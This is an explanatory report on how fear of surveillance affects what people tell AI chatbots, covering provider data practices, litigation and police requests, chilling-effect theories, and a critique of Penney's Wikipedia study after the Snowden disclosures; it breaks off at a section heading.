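# How fear of surveillance changes what people tell AI systems

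## Who can read what people tell an AI system

AI assistants, or chatbots, are computer programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. The best known are ChatGPT from OpenAI, Claude from Anthropic and Gemini from Google. Hundreds of millions of people use them for office work and homework, and also for matters they might otherwise take to a doctor or a lawyer, or keep to themselves. Christakis, a lawyer who holds a chair at the University of Grenoble Alpes, writes in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* that a conversation with a chatbot can reveal much of a person's life, while a web search reveals a topic. Christakis cites a Deloitte survey of nearly 4,000 American consumers, in which 62% of those who used generative AI said they would talk to a chatbot about their own medical matters.

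Chatbot companies do not owe users a legal duty of confidence comparable to the one doctors and lawyers owe the people they serve. *From Novelty to Evidence*, a note on chats in litigation by the law firm Tyson & Mendes, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledging that "there's no legal confidentiality for users' conversations." Some users know or suspect this and may change what they type.

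Lawyers and social scientists speak of a chilling effect when people hold back from lawful speech or inquiry because they fear consequences, whether or not those consequences are real. Suppose a woman who is fighting her former husband for custody of their children drinks a bottle of wine most evenings, takes an antidepressant, and wants to know whether she can add a sleeping tablet. Her question is legal, but she may be afraid to ask a chatbot. Not asking it, or asking a pharmacist in another town instead, is avoidance. Asking about the two medicines but leaving out the wine is withholding. Writing that she has a glass at weekends, or that she is asking for her sister, is misrepresentation.

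Whether her fear is reasonable depends on who could see the question, and how likely they are to look.

### Scanning and human review

Software processes what people tell an AI system before any person sees it. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (updated 10 September 2026), the company may monitor any content that users submit or exchange to prevent fraud, illegal activity and misuse. Anthropic likewise runs classifiers, programs that flag conversations for possible breaches of its rules. It is safest to assume that every message is scanned. Scanning also leads to many reports of child exploitation. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearinghouse for such cases between January and June 2026. An ordinary medical question is very different from that material, but providers can keep flagged chats long after users have lost interest in them. Christakis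 found one provider that may keep flagged conversations for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven.

Human review means that company staff or contractors read conversations for safety, quality or training. All five providers that Christakis compared (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI with its chatbot Grok, and DeepSeek) keep the right to do this, but with different limits. Anthropic tells Claude users that, by default, its employees can open a conversation only if the user consents while giving feedback or the company needs to enforce its usage rules. In the second case, only designated members of its safety team may look. If users let Anthropic train on their chats, a small number of training staff may also review them. Anthropic promises in its help page *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* to detach the chats from the user's identity first.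 Google is blunter, asking people in Gemini itself not to enter anything they would not want a reviewer to see.

Removing the account name from a chat protects the user less than it seems to. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) recounts that contract workers who read chats for Meta told reporters they routinely saw information that identified the user. The reporters identified at least one person from chat data that the workers shared. A woman who mentions her town, her medication and her custody hearing has nearly identified herself. OpenAI's transparency page gives figures for government requests and child safety but not for conversations that its staff open, so users can learn that review happens but not how likely it is.

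### Training on chats

King and colleagues at Stanford made the most careful comparison so far of what companies reserve the right to do with chats. They studied the six American members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). For each chatbot, they collected the privacy policy that applied as of May 2025 and the related sub-policies and help pages, 28 documents in all. OpenAI's practices alone were spread over at least six. The researchers coded the documents by hand, mostly using the categories in California's privacy statute.

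The researchers concluded that all six companies train their models on users' chats by default. Anthropic had used only the chats of people who opted in, but announced in August 2025 that it would switch to training by default. The evidence for Amazon is weaker because its written policies didn't mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in the chat window. Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and other identifying details from chats before training. For most business customers, the default was to leave their data out of training.

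King and colleagues studied documents, so their findings show what companies permit themselves to do. Where a policy uses the word "may", they assume that the company does what the policy permits. That is a prudent assumption for a user, but it leaves open how many chats go into any model and in what form.

The defaults have not changed much since. OpenAI still trains on the chats of individual users who do not opt out. ConductAtlas compares Anthropic's July 2026 policy with the version it replaced. The new policy lets users opt out, but Anthropic may still use conversations that its safety systems flag or that users report through the feedback buttons. Christakis found at least two providers where one click on thumbs-up or thumbs-down overrides the opt-out for the whole conversation, without warning. Anthropic keeps chats for 30 days if the user refuses training and, according to its *Updates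 to our Privacy Policy*, for five years if the user allows it. Google users who refuse training generally lose their chat history too, which may be why King and colleagues list an opt-out for Google in their summary table but say in their text that it lacks a clear one.

Could training put the woman's words in front of a stranger? Christakis points to work at Stanford and Yale in which researchers got leading models to reproduce thousands of words of their training text, so the possibility is real in principle. A model picks up a passage more easily when it has met the passage many times, though, and few people's private chats are repeated across the internet. Christakis also put a version of the question to five chatbots, asking about unpublished academic ideas. All five called the risk very low or extremely low, and then went on to recommend precautions, among them disguising the idea under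 another name. A chatbot's answer is poor evidence about its maker's servers. It does mean that some users hear from the product itself that they should hold things back. (Opting out has a side effect too, since it changes whose conversations are left to train on.)

### Advertisers and trackers

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, at first for logged-in American adults on its free tier and its cheapest paid tier, Go. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data*, OpenAI selects ads using signals that include the topic of the current conversation, past chats and the chatbot's stored memories of the user. Personalisation is on unless the user turns it off. Advertisers can report purchases to OpenAI, and OpenAI shares what it calls limited information with marketing partners. The Keyword, a marketing news site, describes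 this information as cookie and device identifiers, which do not contain the text of chats. Anthropic keeps Claude free of advertising, and Google's AI chief, Demis Hassabis, has denied any plans for ads in Gemini.

Jennifer King, the Stanford study's lead author, worries more about inference than disclosure. In Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025), she imagines someone who asks for low-sugar recipes. The system classes that person as medically vulnerable, ads for medicines follow, and eventually the classification reaches an insurer. The example is hypothetical, and King offers no case in which such a classification has reached an insurer.

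Trackers are better documented. These are small pieces of other companies' code that website owners install for advertising, statistics or customer support. For *Tracking Conversations* (2026), Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues opened a new account on each of 20 popular chatbot sites, typed "pregnancy test near me", and recorded what the browser sent while the chatbot replied. They searched this traffic for the prompt, the address of the conversation, and the user's name and email, in plain and encoded forms.

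Seventeen of the 20 sites, all but Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai, sent data to at least one outside company. Fifteen sent the conversation's web address or identifier. These don't contain the text of the chat, but they let the recipient link other data to it, and on some services they might lead to the chat itself. On Claude, Intercom's customer-support tool received the user's name and email address, along with the page title, which included a keyword from the prompt. Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent readable text of both the question and the answer to Microsoft Clarity, which records what appears on a visitor's screen so that the site's owner can replay it. All three name some of their outside partners in their privacy policies but omit Clarity.

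By some estimates, the six companies in the Stanford study account for nearly 90% of American chatbot use, and none of them owns a site that sent readable text to an outsider. The most alarming result therefore comes from chatbots with a small share of the market. The researchers also tested each site with only one prompt, in a browser without tracking protection, and a person may never read a message that reaches an analytics server. Seven of the chatbots had a private or temporary mode, and in that mode the researchers saw no chat content or user identity reach an outside company. That is a good result for a feature whose on-screen notices mostly concern storage and training.

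### Shared links, breaches and employers

Users sometimes make their chats more public than they realize. In 2025, when users shared ChatGPT conversations with others, OpenAI posted them on the open web, where search engines could index them. It removed the feature after a public backlash. King and colleagues found that Amazon also posted shared chats from its Nova chatbot on the open web, without the user's name. These users had chosen to show their chats to somebody, but presumably didn't expect them to be available to search engines.

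Breaches can also expose conversations without the company choosing to share them. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, the second part of the same project, Christakis (2026) lists incidents so far, including open databases, stolen credentials and leaks through sharing features. Christakis argues that laws requiring companies to notify victims help too late, because the damage depends on how much the companies had stored.

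Employers have the easiest access. When someone joins a business account on ChatGPT, its administrators may read that person's chats. Registering a personal account with a work email address also carries risk. OpenAI may tell the employer that the account exists so that the employer can add it to the company's own, and Anthropic may link such an account to the employer's. Using the office's subscription therefore protects a worker's chats from being used for training but exposes them to the employer. For most people, an employer is far more likely than the police to read their chats, though they can avoid this by using a private account and a private email address. Parents can have more limited access. If a teenager and a parent link their ChatGPT accounts, OpenAI may alert the parent to a serious safety concern.

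### Courts

The woman in the example is most afraid of her former husband's lawyer. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, including chats, through a process called discovery. Christakis notes that chats can be demanded this way in ordinary divorces, employment claims and business disputes. OpenAI's April 2026 rules for civil requests make it somewhat harder for a lawyer to get chats directly from the company. OpenAI (2026) asks for details that identify the account, such as an email address, promises to notify the user before disclosure where the law allows, and may object if the lawyer has not first tried to get the chats from the other party. The lawyer would therefore most likely demand the chat history from her.

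Lawsuits can also affect the chats of people who aren't party to them. In the copyright case that The New York Times brought against OpenAI, Judge Wang ordered the company in 2025 to preserve ChatGPT conversations as possible evidence. Business, education and "zero data retention" customers were exempt, according to JustNice's *Your AI Chats Can Be Used Against You* (2026), a blog and not a strong source. Other users could no longer rely on deletion to remove their chats. *The Surveillance State*, the law firm Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's response to the order, advises other lawyers to assume that anything they type is permanent. OpenAI's present policy is to remove deleted and temporary chats within 30 days, with exceptions for safety and for legal duties such as a preservation order.

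In December 2025 the court went further and ordered OpenAI to give the other side's lawyers 20 million conversations. Christakis reports that within three months the demand had grown to about 108 million. The chats are de-identified, and the lawyers are interested in newspaper articles, not users' personal lives. Even so, millions of conversations can be handed over in a lawsuit that the people who had them are not involved in.

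In 2026, American courts considered whether chats with an AI system can be privileged, that is, legally protected from disclosure. In the Heppner case, a former chief executive facing criminal charges in New York had asked a chatbot for reports on his defence strategy and the charges he might face. Greenberg Traurig's *Think Before You Chat* (2026) puts the number of documents at about 31. Judge Rakoff, who called the question one "of first impression nationwide", refused to treat them as privileged. JD Supra's *The Bot in the Witness Box* gives his reasons: a chatbot is not a lawyer, the provider's terms allowed people to review what users typed, and sending the results to a lawyer afterwards does not make them confidential. The second reason means that a company's permission to read chats for its own purposes can weaken a user's claim to keep them from everyone else.

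*Heppner* is less settled on a related protection, work product, which covers material prepared for a lawsuit, and another ruling, *Warner*, conflicts with it on this point. *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, in the Stanford Law Review, argues that Judge Rakoff got this part wrong because the federal rules protect what the parties themselves prepare as well as what their lawyers prepare. Neither protection would help the woman who asked about her sleeping tablets, since she was not preparing a case at the time. In April, Reuters' *Your Chats Can Be Used Against You Warn AI Lawyers* (2026) reported that some American lawyers were telling clients not to confide in chatbots.

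### Police and governments

American law distinguishes account information, such as a name or payment record, from the contents of messages. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2026) argues that both a user's prompts and the chatbot's replies count as contents under the Stored Communications Act, the federal statute that governs when providers may disclose customers' messages. OpenAI makes the same distinction, classifying subpoenas for account details as "non-content requests" and search warrants for chats as "content requests". It has a separate category for emergency requests, where it believes disclosure is needed to prevent death or serious injury.

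OpenAI's published counts, for three half-years, are these:

| Period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

Requests of both main kinds rose about elevenfold in eighteen months, but from almost nothing. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests, and these concerned 84 accounts. ChatGPT had about 700 million users that August, so police or other agencies obtained the chats of roughly one user in eight million. The table excludes secret requests under national security law, because companies may report them only as a range. OpenAI's range for that half-year was 0 to 249.

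These figures don't cover the whole risk, because a company can also go to the police without being asked. OpenAI made over 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. OpenAI's privacy policy allows disclosure to authorities when the company determines, in its sole discretion, that someone has broken its terms or the law. Anthropic's policy of July 2026 allows it on a good-faith belief that disclosure is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm or to enforce its terms, among other grounds.

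The other, newer kind of demand is the "reverse" request, in which police have a prompt and ask the company who typed it. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) describes an American case in which an anonymous suspect shared his ChatGPT prompts with an undercover FBI officer, and the government used them to seek his identity from OpenAI. Abdalla considers that request properly limited, and it helped solve a disturbing child-safety case. The same method could be used to search for everyone who asked about abortion pills. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, uses that prompt as an example of what is at stake and predicts that without a warrant requirement people "would be chilled" in seeking help. This is an advocacy group's forecast, and counting warrants can't test it.

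Few users can judge who is likely to read their chats. Christakis cites a British study in which 76% of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks. People who know that little can easily fear the police, who read almost nobody's chats, yet type without worry into an account that their employer administers.

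## Why being watched might change what people say

What people type to a chatbot depends on who they believe can read it, whether or not they are right. Lawyers and psychologists have several explanations of how this belief leads people to stay silent, edit a question or lie. Some think people calculate the risk, while others think they fall back on whatever seems normal. If people calculate the risk, a company can reassure them by lowering it and publishing the figures. But if the mere reminder of being watched makes people cautious, a privacy notice could make them more so.

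### Weighing a penalty

The idea that speakers weigh the risks before they speak comes from American free-speech law. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court rejected an Alabama libel rule that made critics of officials guarantee the truth of every factual claim. Justice Brennan wrote that critics might withhold even true statements because they doubted they could prove them in court or feared the expense of trying, and so would "steer far wider of the unlawful zone".

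The legal scholar Schauer (1978) built a general theory on this reasoning in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*. He defines a chilling effect as "an act of deterrence" and places its study within decision theory, which concerns how a rational person chooses when the outcome is uncertain. Because courts make mistakes, a person who knows that a remark is lawful still has to allow for the chance that a judge will rule otherwise, and for the cost of the lawsuit even if the judge rules correctly.

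The theory fits into one line. A person asks the question if

b > p × L

where b is the benefit of asking, p is the chance of exposure as the person sees it, and L is the loss that exposure would bring. Take the woman in the custody dispute, with numbers invented for illustration. Good advice about the sleeping tablet is worth 5 to her (b = 5), and her former husband's lawyer reading about the wine would cost her 10,000 (L = 10,000). If she puts the chance at one in a thousand, the expected loss is 10, which is more than 5, and she doesn't ask. If she puts it at one in a million, the expected loss is 0.01 and she asks. She changes her mind at one in 2,000.

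The real chance is not part of this inequality. A user who thinks the police have a one in a thousand chance of obtaining a chat, when in late 2025 the chance was roughly one in eight million, overestimates it by a factor of 8,000 but will still keep quiet. Halving the number of warrants would not change what the user says unless the user heard about it. Users can also underestimate the chance, as when a worker confides in an AI system through an account that the employer administers.

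Guilt doesn't appear in it either. A novelist who asks how fast a certain poison acts has done nothing wrong, but might estimate a one-in-a-hundred chance that a reviewer opens the chat and a one-in-ten chance that the reviewer then mistakes the plot for a plan. The combined chance is again one in a thousand. The novelist can also find another way to kill off the character, so b is small. A real poisoner has more to fear but may want the answer far more, so fear can stop many harmless questions before it stops a dangerous one.

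The woman also has options between asking everything and asking nothing. Suppose she leaves out the wine. The answer is now worth only 3 to her, since it will miss the risk she most needs to hear about, but the record could cost her only 500. A calculating person picks whichever option has the highest value of b minus p × L:

| Chance of exposure, as she sees it | Ask in full | Leave out the wine | Don't ask | Best option |
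|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 4.99 | 3.00 | 0 | Ask in full |
| One in a thousand | −5 | 2.5 | 0 | Leave out the wine |
| One in a hundred | −95 | −2 | 0 | Don't ask |

On these numbers, moderate fear leads to withholding and strong fear to avoidance. The same reasoning can explain misrepresentation. If she writes that it is her sister who drinks a bottle of wine most evenings, the question still contains the medical facts and the answer is almost as useful. Someone who weighs the risks and benefits should therefore be more likely to lie about who the question is about than about the facts the answer depends on.

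### Losses other than punishment

Schauer was writing about the fear of fines, prison and lawsuits, which most chatbot users don't risk. Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, credits the privacy scholar Daniel Solove with widening the theory in the years after the September 11 attacks. Solove included the fear of an embarrassing disclosure, of fraud committed with stolen details, and of being put on a watch list. He also compared the effect of widespread surveillance on society to pollution.

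Researchers who study online privacy describe a similar weighing of risks and benefits, which they call privacy calculus. In this model, people give a company information when what they get in return seems worth the risk. The model suits chatbots well because a chatbot's answer improves as the user supplies relevant facts. Each detail has its own benefit and risk. Mentioning the woman's drinking is risky but helps the chatbot answer, while naming her town adds risk without improving the answer. A user who weighed each detail separately would leave out the town and hesitate to mention the drinking.

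Penney, a legal scholar who has also conducted his own studies, does not think people reason like this. He points to a large body of research in which people rarely know what the law says, seldom compare costs with benefits, and respond only slightly to the threat of punishment. The economist Alessandro Acquisti and others have described a "privacy paradox," in which people say they care about privacy but give it up for small rewards. Acquisti has also found, however, that people who start with more privacy act to keep it. Penney concludes that a theory based on weighing risks is of little use for predicting who will hold back or how much.

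His objection is weaker against chilling effects than against deterrence in general. Much of the research he cites is about whether penalties stop people from committing crimes, which they may badly want to commit. A small fear could be enough to stop somebody from typing an idle question. The inequality can also be useful even if people don't calculate anything, as long as they hold back more when they think exposure is more likely or more damaging.

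### Following the norm

In Penney's own explanation, people who don't know whether someone is watching, or what the watcher would object to, do what they think others would do. He relies on a 1930s experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, who put people in a dark room and asked how far a point of light had moved. The light was still but appeared to move. People gave widely different answers when they were alone, but their answers converged when they spoke them aloud in groups of three. They kept to the group's answer when Sherif later tested them alone. This last result matters if the theory is to apply to private chats, because a chatbot user is also alone.

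Penney argues that being watched makes people more likely to follow social norms, even when it brings no risk. In some experiments, people behaved better near a picture of a pair of eyes, although they knew that a picture can't see or report them. Schauer's and Solove's theories can't explain this, because they depend on people having something to lose. But the evidence about these pictures is mixed. Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, found that the pictures don't make people more generous, while a third, which Penney relies on, found that they reduce antisocial behaviour. A theory of human behaviour needs firmer support than this, though much more research shows that real observers change how people behave.

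Penney's most useful point for chatbots is that fear changes what people say as well as how much. People under pressure to conform say things that are more acceptable. The woman might write "a glass at weekends" because she thinks that is what a responsible mother drinks, without thinking about the lawyer at all. Someone else could write the same words deliberately to protect herself, so the chat alone wouldn't show which explanation was right.

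Conformity is hard to apply to chatbots because there is no settled norm for talking to them. If a user's friends all tell ChatGPT about their marriages, conforming means doing the same. Penney accepts that conformity can make people say more as well as less, for instance on social media where abuse is normal. Because the theory is this flexible, researchers need to establish the norm before they can test it.

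He does make one firm prediction, that more personal threats chill people more. In his 2017 survey experiment, a vague law on online speech had the least effect, surveillance had more, and a legal threat sent to the person had the most. He fits a quadratic curve to these results, but such a curve would pass through any three averages, so only their order counts as evidence. Schauer would have expected the same order, because a personal threat raises p.

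Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2025) develops the conformity theory at book length. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects in the Digital Age* (2026) quotes him as calling the tendency to self-censor "deeply ingrained in our psychology through evolutionary processes". If he is right, some users will hold back even when they know the risk is tiny. Penney also wants courts to recognise chilling effects as real harm. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed the chilling effects of government surveillance as "self-inflicted injuries", and his case is stronger if people don't choose to censor themselves.

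### Hiding and resisting

In 1975, before either Schauer or Penney, the psychologists Gregory White and Philip Zimbardo proposed two mechanisms for the effect, deindividuation and reactance. Festic, Büchi and colleagues explain deindividuation in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026). People like to stand out as individuals where they feel supported, but want to be anonymous where they feel threatened. Surveillance singles them out, so they censor themselves to blend in again. To stay anonymous, a chatbot user might use a private mode or remove all personal details from a question.

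*The “chilling effects” of surveillance on freedom of speech* (Hacking With Care, 2014) describes reactance as the unpleasant feeling that someone has threatened one's freedom. Reactance can have the opposite effect to fear. Users who resent being watched may delete their accounts, but they may also feed the chatbot nonsense or ask forbidden questions on purpose. Of these explanations, reactance fits best with cases where users tell lies that protect nobody.

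Marder, Joinson and colleagues (2016) report in *The Extended Chilling Effect of Facebook* that other psychologists have strongly questioned deindividuation as an account of how anonymity affects people, while studies of surveillance itself consistently find changes in behaviour. The criticism mainly concerns the old claim that people lose their sense of self in a crowd. White and Zimbardo's idea that frightened people look for a crowd to hide in is different and may still hold.

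Festic and colleagues study dataveillance, in which companies or states automatically and continuously collect and analyze people's digital traces. They argue that a person's sense of being watched matters more than whether anyone is actually watching. A news story or an advertisement that seems too personal can strengthen this sense even if the company collects the same data as before.

They also distinguish a chilling effect from the "spiral of silence", a theory that the German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed in 1974. In this theory, people who think they hold a minority view keep it to themselves for fear of isolation, which makes the majority look larger and silences still more people. A spiral of silence requires an audience of peers, but a chilling effect can occur when the only watcher is a company or a government. Penney classes both as conformity, but the distinction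 is worth keeping for chatbots. If the woman doesn't ask about her tablets, no other user notices, so her silence can't spread.

### Reasons to tell a chatbot more

Two forces weaken all of these effects. One is resignation, the belief that the data are already out there and holding back is pointless. A resigned user can know about the surveillance and dislike it. In terms of the inequality, L should count only the extra loss from one more disclosure. If the woman thinks her supermarket, bank and search history have already given away her drinking, she will expect a chat to add little to her loss. She may be wrong, since a lawyer who can demand her chats may never see the supermarket's records. Resignation would also produce what looks like the privacy paradox, with people telling a survey they are worried and then typing everything anyway.

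People also say more to a machine because they feel it doesn't judge them. Researchers have found for years that people admit more to computers than to other people, especially about drugs, sex and suicidal thoughts. In *Why the New Surveillance Doesn’t Feel Like Surveillance at All*, Cotton (2026), a doctoral student in the philosophy of science, compares the chatbot to a maid, who sees the household's secrets because her employer feels no need to keep up appearances in front of her. Cotton adds that the more a program converses, the easier it becomes to forget that a company keeps the record. So talking to a machine may reduce both the shame of confessing and how likely people think it is that anyone will find out, though a lawyer could still obtain the record. A reminder that staff may read the chat should then reduce candor most on shameful subjects, where the machine had the greatest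 advantage over a person.

### Telling the explanations apart

Nearly all of these explanations would fit a drop in sensitive questions after a scandal, so researchers need cases where they lead to different results. For example, a man on disability benefit may want to know how many hours he can work before his payments stop. The question is respectable, but he may fear that a record of it would count against him. He would hesitate to ask if he were weighing the risks, but not if he only wanted to seem normal. Embarrassing topics are less helpful because embarrassment is both a loss and a sign of having broken a norm. For those topics, researchers would do better to vary the risk, for instance by convincing some participants that no person will ever see their words. Those participants' caution should disappear if people are only weighing risks, but some of it should remain if Penney is right.

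The explanations also differ on who is most likely to change what they say. If people are calculating, it should be those with most to lose, such as parents in custody disputes or immigrants without papers, and among people with equal fears, those with the weakest reason to ask. If people are conforming, it should be those least sure what is normal, perhaps people new to chatbots. Festic and colleagues raised the possibility that disadvantaged groups, who already get less out of the internet, are more susceptible, but their own experiment gave no evidence of it. They also warn against relying on comparisons between worried and unworried people, because a chilling effect may be a change in one person's behaviour between occasions, and a sample full of resigned people could hide it.

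People who are cautious because they weigh the risks should relax as the news fades and become cautious again at the next story. Caution that comes from conformity could outlast its cause, as the group's answer did in Sherif's dark-room experiment. Festic and colleagues think repeated short episodes might add up to a lasting habit. If people became resigned to surveillance, their caution would fade even as surveillance increased.

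Records of what people typed are least suited to showing whether they go quiet, leave things out or lie. When people avoid a topic, the number of searches or page views falls. But a woman who asks about her tablets without mentioning that she drinks wine is counted like any other user. A researcher would have to know how much she drinks to detect the omission.

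## Search and Wikipedia use before and after the Snowden disclosures

Counts of searches and page views can reveal avoidance if researchers know when people had a new reason to worry about surveillance. People got such a reason on 6 June 2013, when The Guardian and The Washington Post published secret documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans and, under a programme called PRISM, data from nine large internet companies. The spying was not new, but most people learned of it only then. In a 2014 Pew survey, 87% of American adults had heard at least a little about the surveillance.

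Researchers treat the Snowden disclosures as a natural experiment, meaning an event outside their control whose effects they can study. In a laboratory they would keep some people unaware of the news for comparison, but the disclosures were too widely reported for that. They therefore have to compare people's behaviour before and after June 2013, and rule out other events around that time as causes of any change.

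### Penney's 48 articles

Penney compared Wikipedia use before and after the disclosures in a 2016 article in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal. No list existed of encyclopedia articles that a nervous reader might avoid, so he started from keywords that the Department of Homeland Security had published, which its analysts used to monitor social media. He matched the terrorism keywords to 48 articles on the English Wikipedia. He used the list to avoid picking topics that suited his hypothesis, not because he thought readers knew about it. Some of the articles are alarming ("Dirty bomb", "Suicide attack") and others hardly at all ("Nigeria", "Pirates", "Recruitment").

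To check that the topics worried people, Penney recruited 415 raters through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They scored each topic from 1 to 5 on four questions: whether reading about it could get them into trouble with the government, how private it was, whether they would delete their browser history afterwards, and whether they would avoid it if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The averages were about 2 for the first three questions and 2.62 for the last. Penney reads the higher score as a sign that awareness of surveillance matters, but it is still below the scale's midpoint of 3, so the typical rater leaned towards reading. The differences between topics are more useful, with "Improvised explosive device" scoring 3.46 for avoidance and "Nigeria" 2.07.

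He then added up the views of all 48 articles for each month from January 2012 to August 2014. The total over those 32 months was more than 81 million. Each page load counted as a view, so one person could account for several.

The articles averaged 2,775,709 views a month before June 2013 and 2,249,095 afterwards, a fall of 19% (Penney gives 19.5%). Much of the press coverage, such as the story that Strategic Study India (2016) reposted, reported this as "20 percent". This simple comparison of averages is a poor measure of fear, because any slow loss of interest would also lower the later average.

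### Measuring a break in the trend

Penney's main method, the interrupted time series, deals with this problem. It compares the level and the trend of a measure before and after a dated event. He fitted this equation to the monthly totals:

Y = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × after + β₃ × months since + error

Y is the number of views in a month. "Time" numbers the months from 1 to 32. "After" is 0 through May 2013 and 1 from June 2013 on, and "months since" starts counting at the disclosures. β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the trend before June 2013, β₂ is the sudden jump or drop at the disclosures, and β₃ is the change in the trend. If views had been falling steadily since 2012, the averages before and after the disclosures would differ, but β₂ and β₃ would both be close to zero.

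Two of the months spoiled the fit. Israel fought Hamas in Gaza in November 2012 and again in July 2014, and views of the "Hamas" article rose to 928,533 and 1,220,490, against an average of 71,912 in the other months. Penney reported his results with and without that article:

| Estimated monthly views | All 48 articles | Without "Hamas" |
|---|---|---|
| Trend before June 2013 | +47,038 | +41,421 |
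| Sudden change in June 2013 | −995,085 | −693,617 |
| Change in the trend | −35,518 (not significant) | −67,513 |
| Trend afterwards | +11,521 | −26,092 |

The sudden drop in the first column is about a third of May's views. Penney calls it "over 30%", and the Citizen Lab in Toronto, where Penney was a fellow, announced a fall of nearly 30 percent. Without the "Hamas" article, the drop is 24%. Leaving that article out is reasonable, since a war drew its readers, but Penney's claim of a long-term and possibly permanent chill depends on doing so. After the drop, views kept rising if the article is included and declined month after month if it is not.

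Neither press figure accounts for the loss of traffic across English Wikipedia that June. When Penney ran the same model on all its articles, he found an immediate drop of about 15%. Subtracting that from the drop in the terrorism articles leaves roughly 10%, and this much smaller figure is the fairest summary of his evidence.

Finally, he compared the terrorism articles with others that similar readers might open without worrying. He used 25 articles on domestic-security bodies such as the Coast Guard and 34 on infrastructure, both from the same government document, along with 26 of Wikipedia's most popular articles. He also narrowed the terrorism group to the 30 articles that raters found most sensitive. Views of those 30 immediately fell by 26%. Views of the infrastructure articles fell by 2%, and neither they nor the popular articles showed a statistically significant break, meaning one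 larger than chance would usually produce.

The 25 domestic-security articles are the closest match, and together they showed no significant drop. After Penney removed two with extreme months, "United Nations" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation", the rest showed a drop of 19%. He calls this drop insignificant in his text, but his table gives a p-value of 0.010, which most researchers would call significant. He then corrected for autocorrelation, the tendency of one month's figure to resemble the last. The drop for the security articles shrank to 7% and was no longer significant, while the terrorism articles still lost 25%. The gap between the two groups is therefore 7 percentage points before the correction and 18 after it. Penney ran a separate regression for each group and did not test the gap itself.

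### The Boston bombing and the summer holidays

The study was examined more closely than most because it became evidence in a lawsuit. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, sued the NSA in 2015 and had to show that the surveillance had harmed it. Its lawyers retained Penney, who repeated his analysis in Penney (2018), *Declaration of Jonathon Penney*. The Justice Department hired a statistician at $560 an hour to look for flaws in it. Working from the same data, Salzberg (2019), in *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, rejected the conclusion entirely. Penney (2019), in *Reply Declaration of Jonathan Penney*, answered him point by point three weeks later.

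Some of Salzberg's objections are weak. He points out that 35 of the 48 articles had their busiest month before May 2013 and only two had it in May. But one news story can give an article its busiest month, and a lasting drop of 20% from June onwards wouldn't change which month that was. He also complains that half of the monthly totals fall outside the 95% confidence band around Penney's trend lines, but such a band shows how uncertain the line is and isn't meant to contain 95% of the months.

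Salzberg's argument about the Boston Marathon is much better. Bombs killed and injured people at the race in April 2013, two months before the Snowden stories. Views of "Jihad" rose from under 100,000 to over 200,000, and "Ammonium nitrate", the compound that reporters linked to the bombs, had a similar surge. These spikes come at the end of Penney's "before" period, where they pull the first trend line upwards and make a return to normal look like a sharp drop. Salzberg moved the break in the model to May and then to April, and the change was significant each time. An analyst could therefore have used the same model to seemingly prove that the bombing explained everything.

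Penney replied with a test called leave-one-out cross-validation. He removed one month from the data, fitted the model to the other 31, and measured its error in predicting the missing month. He repeated this for every month, with the break in March, April, May or June. The June break gave smaller errors in 46 of 48 comparisons, including those that left out "Jihad" and "Ammonium nitrate".

The results support a break in June, but less strongly than 46 out of 48 comparisons suggests. All the comparisons use the same 32 months and overlapping sets of articles, so they are far from 48 independent tests. The margin can also be narrow. For total views of the 23 most sensitive articles, a break in June explained 63% of the variation between months and a break in May explained 57%. June did not fit better in two comparisons, both against May. Both used the median article in the larger terrorism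 set, the measure that a few spikes distort least. Penney also did not test a break later than June or a smooth curve. When Salzberg fitted a curve with a single peak, the peak came in September 2012, November 2012 or March 2013, depending on the set of articles.

Three of the 17 months before June 2013 were summer months, compared with six of the 15 from June onwards. If people read less about terrorism in summer, a seasonal drop will appear in the model as an effect of the disclosures. Salzberg found significantly fewer views in summer, but two of the three summers in Penney's data came after the disclosures, so those views would also be low if Penney were right. Penney says there is no reason to expect people to read about terrorism in spring and not in summer. But his own article cites a survey in which 52% of college students used Wikipedia frequently, which suggests a reason, since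 students have summers off. A few more years of data from before 2013 would have shown whether views normally fall in summer.

If fear caused the drop, the most frightening articles should have lost the largest share of their readers, and they did, but not by much. The drop was 24% for the 47 articles excluding "Hamas" and 26% for the 30 most sensitive. The regression output in Penney's reply implies a drop of about 32% for the 23 most sensitive, but that set includes both articles whose readership the bombing had inflated.

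### The choice of articles

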